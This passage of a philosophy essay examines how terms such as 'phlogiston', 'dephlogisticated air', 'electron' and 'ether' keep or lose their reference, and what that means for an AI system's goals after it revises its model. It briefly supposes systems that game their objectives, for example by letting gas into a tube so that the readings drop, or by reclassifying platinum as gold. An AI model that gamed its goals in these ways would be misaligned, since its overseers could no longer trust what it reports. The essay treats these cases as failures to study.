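On the description theory, "dephlogisticated air" can easily refer to nothing. If Priestley's description was "what remains when the substance given off in burning has been taken out of the air", nothing fits it, because burning bodies give off no such substance. Priestley's remark that dephlogisticated air supports burning better than common air would then be about nothing, although he made it after watching a candle burn in a jar of oxygen. If the description is instead "air that contains no phlogiston", every gas fits it, including pure nitrogen.

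The causal theory works well for the jar but badly for phlogiston, because Stahl and his followers wanted a word for whatever is responsible for burning, and that is arguably oxygen. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, finds this problem in the work of Michael Devitt, who held that a theoretical term refers to "those aspects of reality that prompted its use". Something real always prompts the use of a term, so on this account hardly any term could fail to refer. Devitt did not want "phlogiston" to refer to oxygen, and suggested in conversation that the aspect of reality had to be *appropriate*. Cummiskey replies that this doesn't help until someone says what makes it appropriate.

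### Kitcher's reference potential

Kitcher's solution is to ask what each use of the word refers to, rather than what the word refers to in general. In *Genes* (Kitcher, 1982), he calls the event that determines what a particular use refers to its *initiating event*. In such an event, someone, not necessarily the speaker, either is in causal contact with a thing or intends to refer to whatever fits a description. The *reference potential* of a term is the set of initiating events that a community accepts for it. A scientific term usually has several, because chemists who make a substance in different ways find it convenient to identify it in different ways. By using a single word, they assume that all these ways identify the same substance, and they may be wrong.

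*The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) quotes Kitcher's later account of Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air". On that account, the term referred to nothing when Priestley meant the substance left after removing phlogiston, which burning supposedly released, from the air. It referred to oxygen when he meant the gas that he and his mice had been breathing, and much of what he said using the term in this second sense was true and new.

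Kitcher decides which way a speaker meant a word by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said it. He imagines two scientists who each introduce a term by a description and hope that it picks out a natural kind. If it doesn't, one will drop the description and the other will keep it. This difference is worth recording in a goal, because a utility function that contains the variable "dephlogisticated air" doesn't show which scientist wrote it. A designer could easily add an instruction such as "if the description turns out to fit nothing, the term refers to the gas in the jar".

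The philosopher Christina McLeish argues that Kitcher has no principled way to tell the two sorts of use apart. She calls this the discrimination problem and considers three ways to solve it:

- An interpreter could count a use as successful when modern chemistry lets us see oxygen behind it. But then Priestley's success depends on what is in our minds and not on what was in his. This breaks Kitcher's own rule that interpreters should credit a speaker with beliefs and desires connected to the world in much the way that ours are.
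- The interpreter could rely on facts that do not depend on anyone's mind, such as what was in the jar. But the jar held a gas, a product of mercury calx and a thing that feeds flames, and it does not settle which of these kinds Priestley was naming.
- The interpreter could ask what Priestley would have said if he had learned that there was no phlogiston. McLeish doubts that there is always a fact about this, and sees no reason why it should determine what he referred to in the actual world.

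Priestley's account of his experiments supports her. In the passage leading up to the name, he calls the gas in front of him "this new species of air" and says in the same sentence that it contains less phlogiston. He seems to have had both the gas and the description in mind, with no reason to rank them. The third suggestion has another problem, which is that Priestley heard the case against phlogiston at length and was not persuaded. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, similarly objects that the beliefs which fix reference on Kitcher's account are selected in hindsight, but tries to repair the account instead of giving it up.

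This criticism of Kitcher's history looks largely right. It is a weaker objection to Kitcher's idea as advice, because a designer can specify in advance whether the jar or the description takes priority. A system that has to infer its goal from what people say has no such specification, so McLeish's problem fully applies to it.

Bishop and Stich object more generally that Kitcher needs a principle connecting reference with truth to get from "this use refers to oxygen" to "what Priestley said was true". Everybody accepts the principle, but rival theories of reference pick out different relations between words and things, and at most one of those relations can satisfy it. Kitcher never shows that his does. As with the oil law, there is also a gap between reference and goals. Even if "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, somebody still has to show that oxygen was wanted, and the mouse is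 better evidence of that than any theory of reference.

### Psillos's three conditions

Stathis Psillos defends a version of the causal-descriptive theory, which he restates in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). Rivat reconstructs it as three conditions that a thing must meet for a term to refer to it:

1. **Causal link.** People introduce or use the term to pick out whatever causes certain observed phenomena.
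2. **Satisfaction.** The thing fits the core description that the theory attaches to the term, which covers how it brings those phenomena about.
3. **Tracking.** The core description captures the properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is, and that the theory cannot do without when it explains the phenomena.

The first condition, the causal link, supplies a set of candidates. The second, satisfaction, removes those that do not fit, and the third, tracking, is supposed to leave only one. For "phlogiston", oxygen meets the first condition but fails the second, because phlogiston is supposed to be in the fuel and leave it during burning, whereas oxygen is usually in the air and joins the fuel. Nothing else meets both conditions either. Hao adds in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that more detail about the experiments would not help, since nothing has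 those properties under any circumstances. Even Hilary Putnam, who wanted to give past scientists the benefit of the doubt about their mistakes, thought that "phlogiston" could not be read as referring to anything.

Whether "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen depends on what the core description includes. Oxygen fits if the core is "comes off heated mercury calx and supports burning and breathing better than common air", but nothing fits if the core includes "has lost its phlogiston". Deciding how much to include is a problem for any mixed account, and according to Hao, Psillos recognises it as the most serious one for his. In 1999 he required properties that constitute a kind, but by 2012 he required only stable properties that identify the thing. He relies on scientists to decide how many of these to include, and thinks they generally take care to associate enough descriptions with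 a term but not too many. Cummiskey would replace the strict description with a metaphor, so that the referent need only be roughly similar to what the metaphor implies. This makes the description more flexible but leaves open how rough the similarity may be.

Rivat's discussion of phlogiston shows that whether a term refers to anything can depend on one detail. The chemists had clear evidence that burning involves an exchange of some substance, but they could not establish that the fuel gives it off. They would have been justified in speaking of a "principle of combustion" if they had meant whatever is exchanged, in either direction. Used that way, the term plausibly refers to oxygen, but it refers to nothing if its definition also requires the fuel to give the substance off.

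Whether the direction belongs in the core may be a matter of taste for a theory of reference, but it isn't for a goal. Someone who wants phlogiston out of a room wants it out because it comes off fires and spoils the air, and oxygen does neither. This suggests that, for goals, the core description should include whatever gave people a reason to want or avoid the thing. That answers Psillos's question only partly, because people often cannot list all their reasons, and a later theory may split one of the reasons in two.

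### The parts of the theory that survived

Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory correctly described some of the world's causal or lawlike structure, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. Schurz and Votsis give one account of how this could be so. A metal's atoms donate electrons to whatever they bond with when the metal turns to calx, and accept electrons when the calx turns back into metal. "Dephlogistication" and "phlogistication" corresponded to these two processes, respectively. The theory's predictions relied on the processes, and phlogiston itself was an extra assumption that the observations did not settle.

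The chemists' practice supports the same conclusion. A 2018 conference abstract, *Reference, natural kinds and elements*, describes researchers who used names from both theories interchangeably when they wrote to or about someone who held the rival theory. "Dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into other names for oxygen, even though "dephlogisticated" had no equivalent in Lavoisier's theory.

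A goal about a process can survive the loss of the substance that was supposed to drive it. "Keep the iron from being dephlogisticated" becomes "keep the iron from oxidising", and a foundry owner would accept the translation. Schurz and Votsis already knew modern chemistry when they chose their correspondences, so their work is open to Thorsteinsson's complaint about hindsight. But the complaint matters less here than it does to a historian, because a system that has just revised its model can also use hindsight.

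Ladyman does not think it matters much whether the terms refer. He takes the case to fit *ontic structural realism*, roughly the view that the structure of relations in the world is more basic than the objects in it. This is a reasonable position about scientific progress, but it doesn't help a system instructed to fetch something or get rid of it, because the system has to determine whether that thing exists.

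### "Supply the animal with dephlogisticated air"

Suppose an AI system has the goal of looking after Priestley's mouse. It starts with a phlogiston model of chemistry and then adopts Lavoisier's.

The system has to translate "dephlogisticated air" as a single term. The worst approach is to translate the goal one word at a time. If "phlogiston" becomes "oxygen", because oxygen is responsible for burning, then "dephlogisticated air" becomes "air without oxygen", and the system would suffocate the mouse by supplying it.

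If the designer fixed the goal by description, either no gas qualifies or, on the looser wording, the system can choose freely among gases that include nitrogen. Fixing it by a sample works much better, because "gas of the same kind as the gas in this jar" doesn't depend on phlogiston and refers to oxygen in the new model. The designer still has to say what makes two gases the same kind, and a shared origin would be a poor choice. Priestley got the same gas from mercury calx and from a "red precipitate" that he believed to be a different substance (both were mercuric oxide). He also got it from red lead, but a third of the gas from his first batch dissolved in water and was probably carbon dioxide.

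Identifying the gas by its causal role works if the designer picks the right effect. "Whatever makes a candle burn brighter" also covers nitrous oxide, the gas Priestley first thought he had, and the mouse cannot live on it. "Whatever keeps a mouse alive longer than common air does" avoids this error. Identifying the gas by its structural role is riskier than it looks. In the old model, dephlogisticated air was the gas that most readily took up phlogiston, and the modern counterpart is a gas that readily takes electrons. Halogens can also fill this role, as Schurz and Votsis point out, and one of them, chlorine, is poisonous.

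Priestley's nitric oxide test would still have worked as a measurement after the revision, because the reaction doesn't depend on anyone's theory. But in its usual proportions the test barely distinguished oxygen from common air, which is how it misled him. Deferring to Priestley would also have worked, even though he rejected the new model. If the system had asked him which gas he meant, he could have pointed to the jar, and Lavoisier would have pointed to the same one.

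The safest specification combines the sample with its effect on the animal. In the revised model, both identify oxygen. If they had identified different gases, the disagreement would have been a warning to the system. Because they agree, the goal carries over, and chemists on both sides would accept its ranking. The new model may still reveal reasons to change the goal. For example, breathing pure oxygen for days injures the lungs, which nobody knew in 1775.

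### "Remove all phlogiston from the room"

In Lavoisier's model, the amount of phlogiston in any room is zero. A utility function that subtracts a point for each unit of phlogiston therefore gives every outcome the same score, so the goal has not carried over. This is easy to miss because that score is also the highest possible, so a system that only checks whether it has reached its target will report success even in a room full of smoke.

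It could look for the nearest match instead. There are at least four, and each has something in common with phlogiston.

| Candidate | What it shares with phlogiston | Effect of removing it from the room |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | It is responsible for burning | Everyone in the room suffocates |
| Hydrogen | It burns, and it comes off when metals dissolve in acid | Almost none, since air contains hardly any |
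| Electrons | Metals give them up when they turn to calx | The room and its contents are destroyed |
| Carbon dioxide | Burning charcoal and breathing animals add it to the air, and plants take it out | Stale air improves but stays short of oxygen |

No sample settles what "phlogiston" refers to. The closest thing to a sample was inflammable air (hydrogen), which the phlogiston account of how metals react with acid treated as phlogiston itself. A system that used this sample to identify phlogiston would look for hydrogen, find almost none, and conclude that the room was clean.

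A system that rebound its goal from phlogiston to carbon dioxide could keep the level at zero and score perfectly while the people in the room suffocated. A flame or an animal in a closed room uses up oxygen as well as producing carbon dioxide, and removing the carbon dioxide does not put the oxygen back. Carbon dioxide is still the most tempting substitute for phlogiston, because someone who wanted phlogiston out of a room probably wanted air fit to breathe.

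The system should therefore report that the goal is empty, list the candidates, and ask what the removal was for. The work then stops until somebody answers, so a designer might prefer a system that guesses the purpose and carries on. Guessing would be reasonable if the likely purposes all required the same action, but here they don't. The theory connected phlogiston with both fire and bad air, so the person may have been worried about either. Someone who wants fresh air needs more oxygen in the room, while someone who is afraid of fire may want less.

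## The electron

Physicists have revised their account of the electron as thoroughly as chemists revised their account of burning. They no longer believe that electrons follow orbits, that they have exact positions, or even that there is always a definite number of them in a place. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the word "electron" refers to nothing, as "phlogiston" does.

The word "electron" is older than the discovery of the particle. In electrolysis, an electric current splits a compound, and the charge required is proportional to the number of atoms released. George Stoney estimated the charge per atom by dividing the charge that releases a standard quantity of atoms by the number of atoms in that quantity. According to *Subatomic Physics*, his estimate was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ electrostatic units, a sixteenth of the modern value, and in 1891 he named this amount of charge the "electron".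 When J. J. Thomson found particles that carry such a charge, he called them "corpuscles", and he still used that name in his 1906 Nobel lecture. *The nature of the electron* notes that at the time of the discovery, "electron" still meant the particles' charge. A system that followed the word through these years would have seen its meaning change from an amount of charge to a particle.

### Thomson's experiments on cathode rays

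A high voltage across a nearly empty glass tube makes the negative terminal, the cathode, emit invisible rays that produce a greenish glow where they hit the glass. Julius Plücker began studying the effect in 1857, and physicists then argued for forty years about its cause. Eugen Goldstein thought these cathode rays were waves in the ether, the medium thought to carry light. William Crookes thought they were a stream of charged gas molecules. Goldstein calculated that such molecules would travel about 0.6 centimetres between collisions, whereas the rays travelled at least 90 centimetres.

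Nola (2008), in *The Optimistic Meta-Induction and Ontological Continuity*, points out that the two sides could disagree about the rays only because they agreed on which rays they meant. Both sides identified the rays by the kind of tube that produced them and by their effects. If Crookes's phrase "charged molecules" had helped fix the reference, he would have been talking about nothing.

In *Cathode Rays* (1897), Thomson described bending the rays with a magnet until they entered a slit in a metal cylinder. The cylinder received a large negative charge when the rays entered and very little when they missed. Heinrich Hertz had earlier sent the rays between two charged plates and seen no deflection, which counted against the idea that they were charged particles. Thomson at first saw none either. He then found that the rays made the gas left in the tube conduct electricity, so charge drifted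 across and cancelled the field between the plates. In a better vacuum, two volts were enough to bend the rays.

He could now compare the particles' mass $m$ with their charge $e$. Let the plates have length $l$ and the electric field between them strength $F$. A particle moving at speed $v$ spends a time $l/v$ between the plates and accelerates sideways at $Fe/m$, so it comes out at a small angle $\theta$ to its original path. A magnetic field $H$ over the same distance turns it through an angle $\phi$:

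$$\theta = \frac{Fe}{m}\cdot\frac{l}{v^2}, \qquad \phi = \frac{He}{m}\cdot\frac{l}{v}$$

Thomson adjusted the magnetic field until the two angles were equal. It follows that $v = F/H$, and therefore

$$\frac{m}{e} = \frac{H^2\, l}{F\,\theta}$$

He could measure everything on the right-hand side. This method gave ratios between 1.1 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the units of the time, and another method, based on the heat the rays produced, gave between 0.3 and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest ratio previously known, that of the hydrogen ion, was about 10⁻⁴. Changing the gas in the tube or the metal of the cathode made no difference.

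Thomson concluded that all the chemical elements consist of corpuscles. He was wrong, because nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. If "corpuscle" had meant "the sole ingredient of atoms", it would have referred to nothing.

### What physicists gave up

In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom circle its nucleus in certain permitted orbits. The quantum mechanics of the 1920s abolished the orbits. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a limit on how definite a particle's position $x$ and momentum $p$ can be at the same time:

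$$\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge \frac{\hbar}{2}$$

In Bohr's model, an electron in the smallest orbit, of radius $r$, has momentum $\hbar/r$. If its position is uncertain by $r$, its momentum is uncertain by at least $\hbar/2r$, half the momentum. An orbit would require a much more definite position, which would make the uncertainty in momentum larger than the momentum itself.

The same principle has little effect on the electrons in Thomson's tube, which moved at about a tenth of the speed of light. If the position of one of these electrons is definite to a tenth of a millimetre, its momentum can still be definite to about one part in fifty million. Physicists could therefore still draw the electron's path between the plates, though they had to give up its path around the nucleus.

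Later theories removed more. Hao lists most of the properties below.

| Property once thought central | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A definite orbit in the atom | Quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding the electron in each place. |
| A definite position and momentum at all times | The uncertainty principle rules this out. |
| A fixed mass and charge | This is now in dispute, because in quantum field theory the values in the equations depend on the scale at which physicists probe the electron. |
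| A strict location | Relativistic quantum theory does not allow an electron to be wholly inside a bounded region. |
| Strict countability | In quantum field theory electrons are excitations of a field, and there is not always an exact number of them. |

Many physicists and philosophers hold that nothing distinguishes one electron from another, which makes it doubtful that anyone can follow a single electron over time. Experimenters still assume they can. *Are identical quantum particles persistent* (2023) explains that the track in a bubble chamber is a row of separate bubbles. The experimenter assumes that one particle made them all and works out its mass-to-charge ratio from the track's curve.

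### Putnam's benefit of the doubt

Hilary Putnam used Bohr's electron to raise the worry that if later science always finds that the theoretical terms of fifty years earlier referred to nothing, then today's terms probably refer to nothing either. A goal written in today's physics would then have poor prospects. Nola replies that the famous failures are a poor sample, because nearly every element and compound that chemists have named in the past two hundred years is still part of chemistry. His survey is quick, and a list of accepted elements omits those that scientists announced and later withdrew, such as coronium and nebulium. Still, Putnam's induction works only if failures are far more common than they seem to be.

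Putnam's own answer was a principle he called the benefit of the doubt. He held that when speakers pick something out by a description that fits nothing because of their factual mistakes, interpreters should assume they would accept reasonable reformulations of it. Nothing fits Bohr's 1913 description of the electron, but he would have accepted a corrected one and later did, so he was already referring to electrons in 1913. Putnam excluded "phlogiston" because making Stahl's description fit oxygen would take an unreasonable reformulation.

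Bohr's change of mind matters less to this argument than it seems. Priestley never accepted a reformulation, and a more stubborn Bohr might have refused one too, but that would hardly have changed what he was referring to. The principle tells interpreters to *assume* that speakers would agree to reasonable reformulations, so the argument depends on which reformulations are reasonable. Hao objects that Putnam gave no criterion for this.

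Successful prediction can't be the criterion, since the phlogiston theory also made successful predictions. Cummiskey suggests asking whether later research developed the original idea fruitfully, but nobody can know that in advance. Nola lets a term refer to whatever fits its description best, even if the fit is imperfect. If one man killed five of the six women whose deaths the police attributed to Jack the Ripper, and the sixth died of natural causes, the name would still refer to that man. But Nola also requires the best fit to be good enough, and leaves the threshold to intuition.

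Unlike a historian, an AI system's designer can have the system show the reformulation to the people who set the goal, if they are still available, and ask them whether they accept it.

### Instructions for building the apparatus

The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty, whose view Hao discusses, distinguishes two kinds of property that a theory attributes to an unobservable thing. *Detection properties* causally connect the thing to experimental apparatus, as an electron's charge does when it moves the glowing spot in Thomson's tube. *Auxiliary properties* are all the others. Chakravartty thinks successful experiments justify belief only in the detection properties, so these seem like a good basis for reference.

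Hao objects that some detection properties turned out to be false. In a cloud chamber, a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets, and early experimenters reconstructed its path by assuming that it had a definite position at every moment. This assumption was part of their understanding of how the chamber detected electrons, and quantum mechanics contradicts it.

Hao therefore adds the experimental conditions to the description. It is false that electrons always have a definite position and momentum. It is true that they appear to have them in a cloud chamber of a certain construction, because the chamber is far too coarse to register the uncertainty. On Hao's proposal, the description that fixes a term's reference has two parts: the causal properties that the thing shows in the experiment, and practical instructions for setting up the experiment. Physicists in the early 1900s could not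 have known how later theories would limit their own. But they knew how to build a cloud chamber, and one built to their instructions still detects electrons. (Rivat instead has scientists estimate the range over which their theory is accurate.)

Hao illustrates the need for causal properties with a gardener who finds his lettuces destroyed and names the culprit "Snowwhite". When he finds his teacup broken the next morning, he has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite did this too, unless he has noticed something like teeth marks or footprints. Causal properties also distinguish electrons from phlogiston. According to Hao, Hasok Chang argues that a term's reference depends on operational stability, meaning that the procedures associated with the term keep working. Hao replies that the phlogiston chemists also had reliable procedures, but nothing has the causal properties they attributed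 to phlogiston.

The description that attaches a word to a kind of thing may include irrelevant details. If the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere, a cautious physicist might include that location in the description of the electron. Hao thinks this is harmless, because once the word is attached to a kind, it refers to that kind everywhere. Two descriptions can also attach different words to the same kind. For example, physicists named the "beta particles" from radioactive decay before they knew that these were electrons.

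The proposal needs more care with numbers than Hao takes. Hao includes a mass-to-charge ratio about 1,400 times smaller than hydrogen's among the properties by which Thomson identified his corpuscles. The modern figure is about 1,840, so a description containing Hao's number is not exactly true of electrons. Thomson calculated his ratios with simplified theories, and noted that he had ignored the magnetic field beyond the ends of the plates. The distance the spot moves in a tube built to his instructions does not depend on those simplifications.

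Good instructions may also pick out more than one kind of thing. In 1886 Goldstein cut channels through a cathode and saw rays coming out behind it, which he named "canal rays". His description was practical and repeatable, but canal rays turned out to be positive ions of many kinds, which magnets deflect by different amounts depending on the gas. Thomson had checked for this with cathode rays by changing the gas in his tube, and found the same deflection each time.

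In *Hidden entities and experimental practice*, Arabatzis disputes Ian Hacking's argument that being able to manipulate electrons is the best evidence that they exist. He points out that physicists manipulated cathode rays for decades without knowing what they were, and he gives more weight to the agreement between different experiments. Pieter Zeeman, whose work *Spin* (2008) recounts, saw in 1896 that a magnet broadens the lines in the spectrum of sodium, and used a formula from Hendrik Lorentz to calculate a charge-to-mass ratio for the particles responsible. The ratio was close to the one for cathode rays, as were later results for beta particles and for the particles that hot metals emit.

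This agreement did not depend on a shared theory. Arabatzis notes that Walter Kaufmann in Germany took cathode rays for ether waves and Paul Villard in France took them for charged hydrogen, yet both accepted the same ratio as Thomson. The best explanation of why "electron" kept its reference seems to be that several independent procedures led to the same kind of thing without relying on the properties that physicists later stopped attributing to it.

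### Letting the later theory decide

Iikawa and Sasaki (2024), in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, instead use the later theory to determine what an old term refers to. On their account, the term refers to whatever uniquely fits the core description that the relevant future theory associates with it. The two theories must also share some descriptions, and the later core description must explain why those are true. For example, Lavoisier wrongly believed that oxygen was the source of all acids, but he still referred to oxygen because modern chemistry shares his description of how to produce the gas and explains why the method works. By the same reasoning, Thomson's "corpuscles" were electrons because modern physics shares his description of how they are deflected and explains why it is true.

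An advantage of this account is that early scientists don't need to have got the central facts right. Hao objects that the account doesn't require a causal link between the term and any observed phenomenon, so it treats things scientists found in experiments the same as things they only conjectured.

Goals raise a further difficulty. Eighteenth-century chemists identified gold partly by the fact that it dissolves only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids, but platinum also dissolves only in aqua regia. Some philosophers hold that if chemists had decided to call both metals "gold", earlier uses of the word would have referred to both. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that later decisions can settle earlier reference in this way. But an AI system that revises its own model also produces the later theory. If its goal is to collect gold, and platinum is cheaper, the system could make its task easier by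 adopting a classification that counts both metals as gold.

On this account, later theorists can still be wrong. Their core description may fail to pick out a single kind, or they may misreport what earlier speakers believed. A record of the original experiments would therefore limit what the system could claim, but it would not remove the problem, because Iikawa and Sasaki let the later speakers' intentions determine which of the shared descriptions count.

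### "Send fewer electrons through this tube"

Suppose an AI system runs a cathode-ray tube, and its goal is to send fewer electrons through it. The system starts with Bohr's model and later adopts quantum mechanics.

The designer might have defined an electron as a particle that orbits the nucleus when it is in an atom and has an exact position and momentum at all times. The new model has no such particles, so the number passing through the tube is zero at any current. Like the goal of removing phlogiston from a room, this goal gives every outcome the best possible score. Looking for the nearest match might be worse, because large objects come closest to having an exact position and momentum, and the system might start keeping dust out of the tube.

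Under the other definition, which follows Thomson and Hao, electrons are whatever leaves the cathode in a tube built to given instructions and moves the spot by a specified distance at a specified voltage, whichever gas the tube contains. Adopting quantum mechanics does not change what happens in such a tube, so the definition still picks out electrons and the goal can still be used to rank outcomes.

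The ranking also stays the same if the value used for the electron's charge is wrong. Thomson collected a total charge $Q$ from $N$ particles, so that $Q = Ne$. On some occasions he collected enough in one second to change the voltage of a 1.5-microfarad capacitor by 20 volts, which is 3 × 10⁻⁵ coulombs. This is about 190 trillion electrons using the modern value of $e$ and about 3,000 trillion using Stoney's. With either value, half the charge means half the electrons. But whether a system met a goal with a fixed limit, such as "no more than 500 trillion a second", would depend on the value of $e$.

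The designer has to use the deflection to say what an electron is, without making a small deflection the goal. Thomson's paper reports that with too much gas in the tube, the spot goes back to its undeflected position while the rays are still passing. The gas also lets charge leak out of the collecting cylinder, so the electrometer reading levels off although, in Thomson's words, "the rays continue to pour into the cylinder". A system whose only goal was low readings could therefore let in some gas and leave the beam on.

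The definition settles less about cases further from the apparatus. A three-gram copper coin contains about 8 × 10²³ electrons, over four billion times as many as Thomson's beam delivered in that second. If the word refers to the same kind of thing everywhere, as Hao argues, then dropping the coin through the tube severely violates the goal. But someone who was worried about the beam overheating the glass would not mind the coin. Thomson's instructions establish that the coin contains electrons, but not whether they were supposed to count toward the goal.

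The system would need new tests in other settings. Philipp Lenard let cathode rays out of the tube through a thin metal film, and they travelled about half a centimetre through air before fading substantially. Magnets still deflected them, and they still made materials glow. A designer could let the system extend the word "electron" in the same way, one setting at a time, as long as each new setting shares a test with a setting that people have already accepted.

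Shared tests help less when the number of electrons is indefinite. At the energies in Thomson's tube, quantum field theory agrees almost perfectly with a simple count. In a high-energy collision, new electrons can appear together with their positively charged counterparts, and there may be no exact number of electrons while the particles interact. "Fewer electrons" then has no definite meaning until someone specifies where and when to count. Counting at a detector after the collision would give a definite answer, but it isn't clear from the original goal whether that is the number that matters.

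## The luminiferous ether

Philosophers mostly agree that "electron" kept its reference and that "phlogiston" never referred to anything. They disagree about "luminiferous ether", the nineteenth-century name for the medium in which light was supposed to travel. Physicists no longer believe in this medium, but they now use the electromagnetic field to explain most of what the ether was meant to explain. Some philosophers conclude that "ether" was an early name for the field.

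### A medium for light

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, did not believe it. He worked out that, if the theory were true, the shadow of a small round disc would have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. Waves that pass the edge of the disc all travel the same distance to that point, so they arrive in step and reinforce each other. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot.

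Sound travels through a medium such as air, and physicists assumed that light needed a medium too. This medium, the ether, had to fill the space between the stars. By 1821 Fresnel had concluded from work on polarised light that light vibrates only at right angles to its direction of travel. Such waves can't pass through the body of a gas or liquid, which does not spring back when its layers slide past each other, but they can pass through a solid. The ether therefore had to be something like an elastic solid, stiff enough to carry waves at 300,000 kilometres a second, though planets moved through it without slowing down.

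In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell explained electric and magnetic forces as states of a medium. He calculated how fast a disturbance would cross this medium, got a figure close to the measured speed of light, and concluded that light was such a disturbance. He believed in the medium mainly because light's energy has to be somewhere while it travels, as in the eight minutes sunlight takes to reach the Earth. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) quotes Maxwell's conclusion that, while energy is in transit, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists."

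### Four per cent

Fresnel also worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. Suppose light in air meets glass head-on. Let the amplitude (greatest displacement) of the incoming vibration be 1, that of the reflected vibration $r$, and that of the vibration entering the glass $t$. Glass slows light by a factor $n$, its refractive index, which is about 1.5. Fresnel supposed that the ether in glass is as stiff as the ether in air but $n^2$ times as dense.

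The ether does not tear at the surface, so its displacement just outside the glass equals its displacement just inside:

$$1 + r = t$$

No energy disappears either. The energy that a wave delivers each second is proportional to the density of the medium, the speed of the wave and the square of the amplitude. In glass the density is $n^2$ times as great and the speed is $1/n$ times as great, so

$$1 - r^2 = n\,t^2$$

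Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$r = \frac{1-n}{1+n}$$

For glass, $r$ is −0.2, and the minus sign means that the reflection reverses the vibration. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects 4% of the light.

In modern electromagnetism, the amplitude is the strength of the electric field, and the glass contains no ether. The field along the surface is the same on both sides, which gives the first equation again. The energy delivered each second is still proportional to $n$ times the square of the amplitude, which gives the second. Fresnel's formula follows as before, so glass still reflects 4% of the light.

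The formula did not depend on Fresnel's version of the ether. In the 1830s James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann assumed that the ether has the same density everywhere and varies only in stiffness. This makes $r$ equal to +0.2, but the reflection is still 4%. In modern terms, Fresnel's displacement behaves like the electric field and theirs like the magnetic field.

### Looking for the ether wind

If the Earth moves through the ether at speed $v$, light should take slightly longer to go a distance $L$ and back along the direction of motion than across it. With $c$ for the speed of light, the two times are

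$$\frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-v^2/c^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

and they differ by about $(L/c)(v^2/c^2)$. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the difference is tiny. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used mirrors to fold a path of about 11 metres onto a stone slab floating in mercury. Light that had travelled both ways recombined to form a pattern of bright and dark bands. Turning the slab through a right angle should have moved the pattern by 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley saw less than a twentieth of that. Since the shift depends on the square of the speed, the Earth's speed through the nearby ether had to be less than a quarter of its speed round the Sun.

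Michelson was inclined to think that the Earth carried the nearby ether with it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed instead that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by the factor $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, which makes the two times equal. Lorentz extended the theory until hardly any experiment could have revealed the motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same results from two principles: the laws of physics and the speed of light are both the same for everyone in uniform motion. His theory did not require a state of rest in the ether, and he called the ether superfluous.

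Philosophers often date the change earlier, saying that Maxwell or his followers replaced the ether with a field that exists in its own right. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, calls this history badly distorted. The people who used the word "ether" most successfully considered its mechanical nature essential.

### Laudan's argument from past failures

Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, and many argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Some infer that the main terms of a successful theory probably refer to things that exist. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) uses the ether to argue against this inference. Ether theories explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation, and they predicted the bright spot. Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical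 entity in natural philosophy. The atomic theory of the same period did much worse, although atoms exist. Laudan also lists other successful theories whose central terms seem to refer to nothing, including the crystalline sphere theory of ancient astronomy and the vital force theories of physiology.

If realists claim only that some of a successful theory's terms refer, then, as Laudan points out, the theory's success gives no reason to insist that any particular old term have a referent in a new theory. Likewise, an AI system may have predicted very well with a model in which the one variable used in its goal refers to nothing.

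Some critics reply that Laudan's examples don't show that success is a bad test of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* illustrates Peter Lewis's version of this argument with numbers. Suppose that one theory in fifty is true, that true theories always succeed, and that only 5% of false ones do. Success is then strong evidence, since it raises a theory's chance of being true from 2% to about 29%, but most successful theories are still false because there are so many false theories. Other critics dispute Laudan's sample. Moti Mizrahi picked 40 theories at random and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. Ludwig Fahrbach argues that nearly all scientific work is recent and that the best recent theories have been stable. Brad Wray answers that people could have said the same in 1950 or 1890, and in 1890 the theories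 they defended would have included the ether.

These figures are relevant to how often a designer should expect trouble, but they do not show which terms will cause it. The details of the ether case are more useful for that.

### Was the ether the electromagnetic field?

*In defense of convergent realism*, by Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg (1982), contains two replies to Laudan. The first is that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer to anything. The second is that a term may refer to whatever plays the causal role scientists gave it. On this view, "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because the field does what physicists thought the ether did.

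Stanford objects that this lets the word "ether" refer to something real but gives up everything physicists believed about the ether. If a term can refer even when its theory is badly wrong about the referent, then the fact that today's terms refer is no reason to trust today's descriptions. He makes the same complaint about Kitcher, who treated Fresnel's "light wave" much like Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". On Kitcher's account, "light wave" referred to electromagnetic waves when Fresnel meant light, whatever it was made of, but not when he meant a vibration of ether molecules, so the term referred only in the uses that did not depend on the theory.

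This is a serious objection for a realist, who wants to defend the descriptions, but a goal can survive when some of them are wrong. Someone can still want more light on a page even if Fresnel was wrong about molecules.

Psillos tried to keep some of the description. Under his three conditions, the verdict depends on which of the ether's properties belong in the core description.

| Property of the ether | Does the electromagnetic field have it? |
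|---|---|
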